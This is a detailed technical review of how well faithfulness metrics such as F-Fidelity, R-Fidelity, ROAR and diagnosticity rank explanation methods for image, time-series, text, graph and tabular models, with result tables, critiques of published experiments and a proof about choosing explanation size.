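A perfect result is very unlikely to be luck. A result of 0.60 is much weaker evidence, and in the example the cleanest version ranks fourth.

Many of the published correlations have a standard deviation of 0.00 over repeated runs. The metric therefore gives a stable answer for those six versions, but this is little evidence of how it behaves on other data. In a similar test, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) counts each dataset as one observation, because repeated runs on the same data are not independent. By that standard, the F-Fidelity tests provide six observations.

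### Photographs

The table gives the macro correlations for MoRF. A correlation of −1 is ideal, and a positive one means the metric tends to rank noisier versions higher. LayerCAM is related to Grad-CAM but weights each location in a feature map separately.

| Data, network and explainer | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
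| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | +0.81 | +0.99 | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, LayerCAM | +0.77 | +0.98 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | +0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, vision transformer, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

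F-Fidelity is best or tied for best in every row. Fidelity and ROAR do worst with Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where they rank the versions in almost exactly the reverse of the expected order, so an evaluator using either one would conclude that adding noise improves the explainer.

The LayerCAM result is weaker than the paper suggests. Zheng and colleagues write that F-Fidelity "maintains its superior performance" with this explainer, and it does outperform the other three metrics. But its correlation is only −0.26, and a third of random orders would match the expected order at least that well. The micro correlation is −0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the order varies widely.

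For LeRF, all four metrics have a macro correlation of +1.00 in all seven rows. Keeping only the explanation, as LeRF does, therefore does not distinguish good metrics from bad ones on photographs, and the only evidence for preferring F-Fidelity on this kind of data comes from MoRF.

It also makes the comparison between MoRF and LeRF redundant. If the LeRF ranking is identical to the expected one, correlating MoRF with either must give the same number. One row of the published results is inconsistent with this. In the micro correlations for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, F-Fidelity's MoRF ranking has a correlation of −0.71 with the expected order and −1.00 with the LeRF ranking, although LeRF matches the expected order at 1.00. The corresponding figures for R-Fidelity in the same row are 0.09 and 0.01. Both gaps are too large to be rounding, so the row probably contains misprints. In the paper's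 text, F-Fidelity's MoRF correlations for this explainer run from −0.60 to −0.71, which suggests that −1.00 is the misprint.

### Time series and text

On time series, the LeRF results differ between metrics too. These are again macro correlations.

| Data and network | Removal order | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler, LSTM | MoRF (ideal −1) | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
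| Boiler, LSTM | LeRF (ideal +1) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Boiler, convolutional | MoRF | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Boiler, convolutional | LeRF | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, LSTM | MoRF | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PAM, LSTM | LeRF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional | MoRF | +0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PAM, convolutional | LeRF | 0.96 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

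F-Fidelity's clearest advantage outside photographs is on the Boiler LSTM. Zheng and colleagues could not compute micro correlations for Fidelity or ROAR there because the six versions of the explainer tied at some sizes. They would tie if the model, with so many time steps missing, made the same prediction for every recording whatever the explainer had chosen.

On text, plain Fidelity does about as well as the newer metrics. With an LSTM, Fidelity, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity all have perfect macro correlations on both SST2 and BoolQ. With a transformer, all three are perfect on BoolQ, and on SST2 Fidelity's MoRF correlation is −0.94, equivalent to one swap in the ranking. F-Fidelity's micro MoRF correlation with the LSTM on SST2 is −0.99, slightly behind the other two at −1.00. Zheng and colleagues did not run ROAR on text.

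They attribute this to text models' tolerance of missing words. They advise measuring how much accuracy the original model loses under random masking before choosing a metric. Readers can compare this advice with their ranking results.

| Data and network | Accuracy lost with 10% masked | Fidelity, MoRF | Fidelity, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, LSTM | 2.6 points | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, transformer | 7.6 | −0.94 | 1.00 |
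| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 10.4 | −0.94 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, LSTM | 18.6 | −0.98 | 0.22 |
| Boiler, convolutional | 24.3 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.4 | −0.68 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Grad-CAM | 31.4 | +0.81 | 1.00 |

The rule works for models that lose less than about 10 points, where plain Fidelity makes at most one small mistake by area. It is much less predictive among fragile models. The convolutional network for Boiler is more fragile than the LSTM, yet Fidelity ranks its explanations far better. On a single ResNet, Fidelity ranks one explainer's versions roughly correctly but reverses the order of the other's. An evaluator can therefore use fragility as a warning that plain Fidelity could fail, but not to determine whether it has.

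### How much fine-tuning adds

R-Fidelity removes part of the explanation, as F-Fidelity does, but uses the original model and has no cap on removals. Zheng and colleagues report results for 15 combinations of data, network and explainer. R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity have perfect macro correlations in the same 12, and plain Fidelity has them in four. By this measure, most of the improvement over plain Fidelity therefore comes from partial removal, which requires no training.

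F-Fidelity does better in the other three cases: Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, and Integrated Gradients on the Boiler LSTM. Fine-tuning is a likely reason for the better ranking on Boiler, since it cut the LSTM's loss at 10% masking from 18.6 points to 4.0. The cap on removals may also contribute, since it is another difference between the two metrics.

A perfect correlation also leaves no room for improvement, so the 12 ties don't prove that the metrics are equally good. Smaller steps in noise might separate them. Zheng and colleagues report that F-Fidelity produces larger gaps between the versions' scores than R-Fidelity does on time series, but that the two barely differ on text. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of those gaps, but larger ones would make a ranking less sensitive to a small test set.

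This is a reason to try R-Fidelity first when there is only one model to explain. It requires no fine-tuning, so it avoids the objection that a fine-tuned copy may rely on different features from the original.

### Whether more noise is really worse

The expected order is only correct if the starting explainer is better than guessing. Suppose the model is additive, the components in an explanation of size s contribute a each on average, and the components of the whole input contribute b each on average. If noise replaces a share p of the explanation with components chosen at random from the whole input, the expected drop from removing the explanation is

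s · [ (1 − p)·a + p·b ]

This falls steadily as p rises if a is greater than b. If a equals b, the six versions are equally good, so they have no true order. If a is less than b, noise improves the explanation, and a metric that gives −1 is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues chose well-known explainers for this reason, but a well-known explainer can still do worse than a random ranking. Integrated Gradients, their starting point for time series and text, was one of the explainers that did so when Hooker and colleagues removed the top pixels of photographs. The different metrics agree almost perfectly on text, which suggests that Integrated Gradients is better than random there.

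Models that are not additive cause another problem, because noise can make an explanation less sufficient and more necessary at once. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and Grad-CAM highlights only one. Removing that dog leaves the other, so the model can still predict "dog", as in the earlier example of two equal features. Removing a noisy explanation of the same size deletes some pixels from both dogs and may change the prediction more. Fid+ would then rise with noise even though the metric is working correctly. This could explain some of the reversed MoRF rankings for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the LeRF rankings are perfect, though nobody seems to have checked.

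### The shape of a noisy mask

Noise also changes the shape of the mask. The top pixels of a clean Grad-CAM heatmap form a solid region, which noise breaks into scattered pixels. The F-Fidelity paper does not separate the effect of shape from the effect of faithfulness, so what follows is an inference from results in other studies.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that scattered patches harmed ResNet-50 more than solid salient regions did. If the CIFAR-100 ResNet behaves the same way, noisier versions of Grad-CAM will do more damage under plain Fid+ because they are scattered, which fits the correlation of +0.81. Under Fid−, the clean version would instead score better, even if it had found nothing important, because a solid patch of visible pixels is probably easier to recognize than isolated pixels on a black background. This may explain some of the perfect LeRF results.

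F-Fidelity could have the opposite problem. A copy of the model fine-tuned on images with scattered missing pixels becomes robust to them, but it is trained less on solid holes. Removing the pixels highlighted by the clean, compact explanation might then reduce the model's performance more, which would move the ranking toward the expected order. Some of the improvement from +0.20 with R-Fidelity to −0.60 with F-Fidelity may therefore come from the kind of mask used in fine-tuning.

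The ROAR results don't fit this account. Song and colleagues showed that a retrained network performs much better with scattered missing pixels than with a solid missing rectangle, so ROAR should favor the clean version of Grad-CAM, but its correlation is +0.99. Zheng and colleagues blame information leakage and possible convergence problems in retraining. Leakage is plausible because the shape of a clean mask may reveal the class, and noise would destroy that information.

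An evaluator could settle this by degrading the explanation without breaking up its mask, for example by shifting the heatmap across the image or swapping it with another image's heatmap. Selbæk and Hammer include such a control for tabular data. Their explanations are curves that give each feature's effect at each of its values, and the control shuffles the effects among the values, which preserves their sizes but removes their link to the feature values.

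They applied their degradation test to six metrics, not including F-Fidelity, and several established ones failed. Infidelity, which compares the output changes an explanation implies with those that occur, failed on the shuffled explanation. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated the scores are, gave better results to degraded explanations than to intact ones. Neither is computed using the model, so it isn't surprising that they can't detect damage to an explanation of it. Still, the result shows why a metric should pass a test with a known order before anyone uses it to rank explainers.

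Another limit is that Zheng and colleagues replace missing pixels and words with zeros, and mention blur only as something to try later. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings change with the replacement value, so the rankings here might change too.

### Agreement between the removal orders

Following Rong and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues count a strong correlation between MoRF and LeRF in a metric's favor. This is reasonable in the noise test if noise makes the explanation worse at identifying both the most and the least relevant features, but two rankings can also agree because both contain the same error.

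In the micro correlations for the Boiler LSTM, for example, F-Fidelity's two rankings correlate with each other at −0.97, very close to the ideal, but with the expected order at only −0.78 and 0.79. R-Fidelity's rankings agree less well with each other, at −0.81, but its MoRF ranking is about as close to the expected order, at −0.79. An evaluator who saw only the agreement between rankings would be much too confident in F-Fidelity here.

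With real explainers, the two orders may also validly produce different rankings, since one tests necessity and the other sufficiency. A metric that always made the two rankings match would hide that difference.

### Ranking different explainers

All six versions in each test come from the same explainer, but people usually want to compare different explainers. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients differ in how smooth their maps are, how they treat negative evidence and which baselines they use. Adding random noise does not reproduce these differences. A metric could therefore detect noise perfectly and still rank, say, every smooth explainer above every detailed one.

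Zheng and colleagues compare two different explainers, Grad-CAM and gradient saliency. On Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM does better on both scores, with a higher FFid+ (0.229 against 0.202) and a lower FFid− (0.055 against 0.105). It also does better on both in their ImageNet test.

Neither comparison has a known correct answer. Zheng and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to score better because its heatmaps are more focused and less noisy, and they count the result as a success for F-Fidelity. But a focused heatmap isn't necessarily faithful, so the result shows that F-Fidelity can distinguish the two explainers and ranks them as the researchers expected, not that Grad-CAM is more faithful. Grad-CAM's compact masks may also give it an advantage on a copy of the model fine-tuned with scattered masks.

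Results for individual images can also differ from the average. In one of the five Tiny-ImageNet examples, saliency has an FFid− of 0.0048 and Grad-CAM has 0.029. Lower is better, but the table marks Grad-CAM as best, so either a number or the marking is wrong.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the F-Fidelity rankings as of December 2026. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu et al. (2026) present their own metric, FUD, which is also designed to account for the data distribution. They report that its evaluations of explanations differ significantly from those of earlier metrics, and they describe FUD's evaluations as more reliable.

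A broader test would use pairs of explanations from any source, as long as one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues proposed such a measure for feature attribution in 2022. They called it diagnosticity, and it is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the more faithful explanation the better score. Six noisy versions form 15 pairs, so a metric that swaps two neighbors in the true order has a diagnosticity of 14/15, or 93%, and one that gives the order 2, 4, 3, 1, 5, 6 has 11/15, or 73%. Guessing would average 50%. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses diagnosticity for explanations written in ordinary language, and it creates its pairs by editing the model instead of adding noise to the explanation.

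## Checking a metric against models whose explanation is known

The degradation test assumes that its starting explainer is reasonably faithful. An evaluator can avoid this assumption by explaining a model simple enough to read, or by planting a pattern in the data that determines the label. Without a known explanation, the evaluator can still check whether a metric gives consistent results and distinguishes real explanations from random ones.

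### Reading an explanation off a decision tree

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees that predict a number from an image. Each step in the tree compares one pixel with a threshold, and the result determines the next step, until the path reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Changing a pixel that is not on the path doesn't change the prediction, so they gave those pixels a score of zero. They scored the pixels on the path by impurity, a measure of how much the training labels vary at that point in the tree.

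One study trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another tree on similar images with textured backgrounds. The label depends on how many of each shape there are. The study applied four metrics to the trees' own explanations of 2,000 further images. Faithfulness Estimate changes one part of the input at a time and correlates that part's attribution score with the change in output. Faithfulness Correlation does the same for groups of pixels. Region Perturbation is the AOPC score of Samek and colleagues, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the explanation implies and the actual change.

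| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

According to the abstract, the best metric missed the expected value by 30%, although 0.787 is only 21% below that value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use.

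That conclusion is too strong, because the tree gives the right list of pixels but not necessarily the right scores. Suppose a tree first tests whether pixel A is on. If A is off, it predicts 8. If A is on, it tests pixel B, and predicts 8 if B is on and 0 if B is off. For an image with both pixels on, switching off A changes nothing and switching off B lowers the prediction by 8. If all four combinations are equally common in training, the variance of the labels is 12 at the first split and 16 at the second, so A scores 12 despite having no effect, and B scores 16. In an image with thousands of other pixels with zero score and zero effect, the correlation between scores and effects is about 0.80, so a Faithfulness Estimate of 0.80 would be the correct result.

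The expected values for the other two metrics are also doubtful. Region Perturbation is an average drop in output, and a correct explanation need not make that drop equal 1. Infidelity depends on the units of the scores. The labels lie between −0.92 and 0.92, so the tree's output cannot change by more than 1.84, and an explanation with all scores at zero would have an infidelity of at most 3.4. Infidelity reaches 481 on images with a black background, which must be because the impurity scores are on a different scale from the output.

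Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to out-of-distribution inputs, since a blacked-out pixel stands out more against a texture. This cannot explain much of the shortfall on black backgrounds, where blacking out pixels hardly changes the picture. A simpler reason is that a pixel on the tree's decision path may already be black, so blacking it out has no effect even though its score is positive. Out-of-distribution inputs also affect a tree less than a neural network, because a tree applies fixed thresholds to a few pixels and ignores the rest. The textured images lowered both correlation metrics sharply, but Region Perturbation rose slightly, contrary to the paper's statement that all four metrics got worse. Each dataset also had its own tree, so the background was not the only difference.

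The study's biggest limitation for ranking explainers is that it scored only the supposedly perfect explanation. A metric that gave it 0.79 and every other explanation less would rank them all correctly. Selbæk and Hammer write that several metrics fail to recover the correct scores on transparent models, "and hence reliable rankings", but failing to recover the scores does not imply that the rankings are unreliable.

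A linear or additive model would make a fairer test, because the exact effect of removing each feature is known. Dembinsky and colleagues list both among the transparent models that researchers have used to check explainers, along with small neural networks with hand-set weights. Correctly ranking several explanations of such a model would show that a metric works when unfamiliar inputs are not a problem, but the metric might still fail on a deep network.

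Selbæk and Hammer's metric has passed a similar test. It adds up the feature effects that an explanation describes and measures how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. They prove that when features are independent, partial dependence curves, which plot the model's average prediction against the value of one feature, give the best possible additive reconstruction. These curves did score slightly higher than SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. The guarantee fails when features are dependent, and on real data 48% of the scores for other explainers were above the theoretical maximum.

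### Planted subgraphs

In their graph paper, Zheng and colleagues define what a correct metric has to do. Take a set of classifiers and a set of explainers. A metric Fid, where higher is better, is well-behaved on these sets if, for every classifier f and every pair of explainers Ψ₁ and Ψ₂,

I(Ŷ; G | Ψ₁) ≤ I(Ŷ; G | Ψ₂) exactly when Fid(f, Ψ₁) ≥ Fid(f, Ψ₂)

Here G is the input graph, Ŷ is the classifier's output, and I is the information that the graph still provides about the output once we know that it contains the explanation. A better explainer leaves less information, so the metric must give it a higher score. The definition concerns only the order of the scores, so it is better for judging rankings than the decision-tree test. It also depends on the chosen sets, so a metric may be well-behaved for some models and not for others.

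Zheng and colleagues prove that the plain difference Fid+ − Fid− is well-behaved for a classifier that checks only whether one fixed subgraph is present, and for explainers that differ in how often they return that subgraph. In their counterexample, the label is 1 if a large graph contains a particular ring through all its nodes, so the ring is the correct explanation. The classifier follows this rule but also outputs 0 for any graph with less than half the usual number of edges. It outputs 0 both when the ring is missing and when only the ring is left, so Fid+ equals Fid− and their difference is 0 for the correct explanation.

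They calculate that a random selection of just over half the edges scores higher than the ring if most graphs contain a ring. But by their definitions the random selection should also score 0, because it almost never includes the whole ring. The counterexample still works, since a good metric would not give a correct explanation and a random one the same score.

Zheng and colleagues use four datasets. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach rings and 3×3 grids, respectively, to a large tree, and the network classifies the nodes. In BA-2motifs, each graph contains either a house shape or a five-node ring, which determines its class. In MUTAG, they accept both NH₂ and NO₂ groups as the pattern. They made candidate explanations by deleting up to 90% of the pattern's edges and adding up to 90% of the other edges. They then correlated each metric with the number of edge edits between a candidate and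 the pattern, comparing only candidates with the same share of added edges. These candidates are also degraded, but they start from the planted pattern instead of an explainer's output.

The table gives results for two kinds of graph network, GCN and GIN, with R-Fidelity set to remove a tenth of the chosen edges.

| Network and data | Fid+ (ideal −1) | RFid+ (ideal −1) | Fid− (ideal +1) | RFid− (ideal +1) |
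|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

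R-Fidelity recovers the planted order almost perfectly in seven of the eight rows, while plain Fidelity often produces an order unrelated to it. For one MUTAG molecule, keeping only the accepted pattern lowered the label's probability by 0.627, but keeping only a wrong explanation, ten edits away, raised it by 0.030. Plain Fid− therefore ranked the wrong explanation higher, since a lower score is better. R-Fidelity ranked the two correctly, scoring the accepted pattern 0.303 and the wrong explanation 0.352.

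The result depends on removing only a small part of the explanation. On Tree-Cycles, RFid+ began to rank explanations in the wrong direction when it removed more than 20% of an explanation's edges. The graph experiments therefore don't directly support F-Fidelity's default of removing up to 50%, although that method's fine-tuning may make larger removals safe.

### Whether the network uses the planted pattern

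All the metrics reverse the expected order for GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on this dataset, but its test accuracy there is 97%, compared with 94% for the GCN, for which R-Fidelity recovered the expected order perfectly. Alternatively, GIN may classify the nodes by something other than the whole grid, in which case the expected order is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues assume that accurate networks use the planted patterns, although their networks' accuracy on MUTAG is only about 81%. In its online catalog of explanation metrics, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) identifies this as the central assumption of all tests based on known patterns in data, and adds that some synthetic datasets allow more than one valid reason for a label.

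BA-2motifs may be one of them. The house is the five-node ring with one extra edge across it, which makes six edges in total. A network could tell the classes apart by detecting the extra edge alone. An explanation that named only that edge would then be faithful, although it would miss five of the six planted edges. For a graph with a ring, the network would base its prediction on the absence of the extra edge, which no selection of existing edges can express.

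Duplicates cause a different mismatch, because one of two identical patterns is sufficient but not necessary. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that for some tasks, a minimal subgraph that identifies the class has zero faithfulness when faithfulness is measured as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also found conflicts between removal metrics and planted features, this time on synthetic time series. Removal metrics often indicated better explanations for one class, while comparison with the planted features favored the other. Nobody independently checked what the models relied on, so either result could be wrong.

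A known pattern can also show whether a metric penalizes unnecessary features. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) scored two masks for the same synthetic digit image, one focused and the other including many features that the model clearly did not use. Both had a Fid+ of 0.876, and the oversized mask had a slightly better Fid− (0.011 against 0.018).

A metric that passes the planted-pattern test ranks explanations by their distance from the pattern. This is the same as ranking them by faithfulness only if the network uses the whole pattern. Planting a backdoor trigger could make this more likely. Such a trigger changes the prediction whenever it is inserted into an input, which is direct evidence that the model responds to it.

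### Agreement across images and metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters and questionnaires give consistent results. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explainers, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings therefore give 1, and random ones give about 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

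The experiment used one convolutional network, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, four explainers and an edge detector that ignores the model. The highest α was 0.48, for the metric that removes the most relevant pixels first. Without the edge detector, which this metric consistently ranked low, α fell to 0.37.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics will not rank explanations consistently on new images. This is a valid concern when scoring a single explanation, but it matters less when comparing explainers on average. One explainer may really be better on some images and worse on others, and the averages over 10,000 images were precise.

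In the clearest failure, the edge detector ranked among the two best methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first, even though its output does not depend on the network. Edge maps give low scores to large areas of flat color, and removing those areas first takes little information from the picture. Removing the most relevant pixels first produced roughly the opposite ranking. Shanklin and colleagues prove that valid criteria can conflict, but their result does not justify a high score for a method that ignores the model.

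Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with each other across images. For SHAP, the AOPC scores for the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A good score is high for one order and low for the other, so this correlation means the two scores disagree, unless they reversed the sign of one score, which they do not mention. The correlation may reflect how fragile each prediction is. If a network barely recognizes an image, removing almost any pixels will lower its confidence.

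In *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, infidelity and one version of monotonicity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric. Explainers can also get similar scores while giving different explanations. In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, two explainers received nearly the same fidelity scores, although their rankings of database columns had a similarity of only 0.68.

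A good metric must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. A metric that ranked the methods in the same order on every image would have a perfect α of 1, even if it put the edge detector first.

### Models that predict alike

Two models can make almost the same predictions from different features. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) used such models to test SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two tabular datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 for California house prices and 27 for wine quality.

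If SHAP ranks different features first for two models, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This was false in 76% of such cases on house prices and 66% on wine, about as often as with random scores, so many differences between SHAP's explanations seem to come from the explainer and not from the models. LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly all the models, so the test rarely applied to it.

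Spieker and colleagues measured sensitivity by shifting one feature at a time, which can miss interactions. They were testing explainers, but the same idea could test metrics. An evaluator could take two models that make similar predictions but are known to use different features, and swap their explanations. A metric that is sensitive to the model should give the swapped explanations worse scores. EVAL-X would fail this test by design, because its score does not depend on the model being explained.

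### Telling explanations from random scores

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) measured the diagnosticity of six metrics, which is how often each metric scores the more faithful of two explanations as better. In each pair, one explanation came from LIME, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients or word omission, and the other gave every word a random score. Word omission scores a word by the drop in probability when it is removed. They drew 8,000 pairs for each of three text datasets and two models, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network.

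| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adds words in order of importance) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of each word's score with the effect of removing it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of top words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
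| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate and require little computation. The last metric looks much worse than guessing, mostly because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0. The metric is uninformative for most inputs, but it doesn't systematically rank random scores higher.

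The test assumes that an explainer's output is nearly always more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails for a share ε of the pairs, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. A failure rate of 5% could therefore explain the whole gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity. Hooker and colleagues found that some common explainers did worse than a random ranking on photographs, so the assumption may be less reliable there.

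An explainer can also have an advantage on a metric that works the same way it does. For example, the explainer word omission and the metric comprehensiveness both measure the effect of deleting words. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, found a clear case on 32 datasets. Feature Ablation scores each feature by the change in output when a baseline value replaces it, and Faithfulness Estimate correlates an explainer's scores with nearly the same changes. For inputs that all the models classified correctly, Feature Ablation averaged 0.81 to 0.94 on Faithfulness Estimate across groups of models with similar accuracy, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP. The two explainers scored nearly the same on Selectivity, which removes features in order of importance.

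High diagnosticity shows that a metric can usually distinguish an explainer's output from noise, which is easier than ranking two reasonable explainers. Even comprehensiveness scored the real explanation no higher than the noise in almost a quarter of the pairs. It could still rank explainers well over hundreds of inputs, as long as its errors don't consistently favor the same explainer.

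## Reading the explanation size off the score curve

An evaluator must still choose the explanation size s for any of these metrics. The explainer's scores often don't help, because they decrease gradually without an obvious gap. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the true size can be read from the shape of the FFid+ curve. FFid+ is the accuracy that the fine-tuned copy loses when the evaluator removes a random share α of the explanation, up to βn of the input's n components.

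With the cap in force, the evaluator removes the same number of components at every explanation size. While the explanation contains only important components, every component removed is important. Once the explanation grows past the true size, it also includes components that hardly matter. The evaluator removes some of these in place of important ones, so the score starts to fall at the true size.

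### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies when five conditions hold:

- Every input divides into r influence tiers, from most to least influential. The tiers can contain different components in different inputs, but their sizes c₁, c₂, …, c_r are always the same.
- The probability of a correct classification depends only on how many components of each tier remain. It equals g(j₁, j₂, …, j_r), where j_k is the number left in tier k.
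- The function g increases in lexicographic order, which is the order of words in a dictionary.
- The explainer ranks components by their Shapley values.
- The fine-tuned copy still predicts reliably when the evaluator removes up to βn components.

In a photograph, the top tier might be the pixels of the object and the second tier the background. Removing any five object pixels would then do as much damage as removing any other five. The object can be in a different place in each image, but it must have the same number of pixels in all of them because the score is an average over many images.

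Lexicographic order compares the top tier first and uses lower tiers only to break a tie, which is a strong assumption. Suppose 20 components are important and 80 are not. Keeping 11 important components and none of the others must be at least as good as keeping 10 important ones and all 80 others. If the model adds up weights, each important component must weigh at least as much as the 80 unimportant ones combined.

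The Shapley value of component i for label y is

S(i) = Σ |m|! (n − |m| − 1)! / n! · [ P(y | x⊙m′) − P(y | x⊙m) ]

The sum runs over all masks m that hide component i, where |m| is the number of components that m keeps and m′ is m with i restored. Restoring any component of a given tier changes the counts in the same way, so all components in a tier have the same Shapley value, and higher tiers have higher values.

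The curve is useful when an explainer ranks the whole top tier first but there is no gap in its scores after that tier. The result covers this case because the proof uses only the order of the components. With exact Shapley values, an evaluator wouldn't need the curve and could count the components tied for the highest score.

### The theorem and its proof

Let e(s) be the expected FFid+ at explanation size s, with α between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and α. Then

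- e(s) rises as s goes from 0 to c₁, and
- e(s) falls as s goes from max(c₁, βn/α) to n.

"Rises" and "falls" both allow flat stretches. The cap takes effect at size βn/α. Requiring β to be no larger than α ensures that this point lies within the input.

To prove the first part, take an explanation of size s no larger than c₁. The explainer ranks the top tier first, so all s components belong to it, and so do the k components that the evaluator removes. The copy still has c₁ − k components of the top tier and all of the lower tiers, which gives it an accuracy of g(c₁ − k, c₂, …, c_r). As s grows, k grows too or stays at the cap. Accuracy therefore falls or stays level, and the loss of accuracy, e(s), rises or stays level. (The proof by Zheng and colleagues prints zeros here in place of c₂ to c_r, as if the lower tiers were missing too. The conclusion holds either way.)

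For the second part, s is at least as large as both c₁ and βn/α, so the cap fixes k at βn. Suppose the explanation grows by one component. The new component ranks last, so it belongs to the same tier as the component before it or to a lower one. The evaluator can draw k components at random from the larger explanation by first drawing k from the old one and then, with probability k/(s + 1), replacing a random one of these with the new component. Each replacement removes the new component from the input and restores one that is at least as influential. Accuracy therefore rises or stays level, and e(s) falls or stays level.

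For example, if an explanation contains only the 20 important components, removing 5 at random always removes 5 important ones. If the explanation grows to 21 by adding an unimportant component, that component has a 5/21 chance of being among the 5 removed, so the expected number of important components removed drops to 4.76. Zheng and colleagues make the same point with the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of important components among those removed.

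The argument still holds if the lexicographic assumption is replaced with a weaker one, that exchanging a removed component for a less influential one never lowers the accuracy. In a model that adds up weights, an important component then only has to outweigh each unimportant one individually, not all 80 together. The weaker assumption also puts the Shapley values in the right order, so the theorem applies to more models than those it is stated for.

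The theorem doesn't cover sizes between c₁ and βn/α if the cap takes effect only after the explanation has grown larger than the top tier. As the explanation grows over this range, the evaluator removes more components from it, but the proportion of important components in the explanation shrinks. These two changes have opposite effects on the score.

### An input with 100 components

Suppose an input has 100 components and only 20 of them matter. For simplicity, let the score equal the share of those 20 that the evaluator has removed, so removing 5 of them gives 0.25. The explainer ranks all 20 first, and α is 0.5. The table gives the expected scores, with the two uncapped metrics for comparison.

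| Score | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 | s = 80 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFid+, β = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.05 |
| FFid+, β = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| FFid+, β = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
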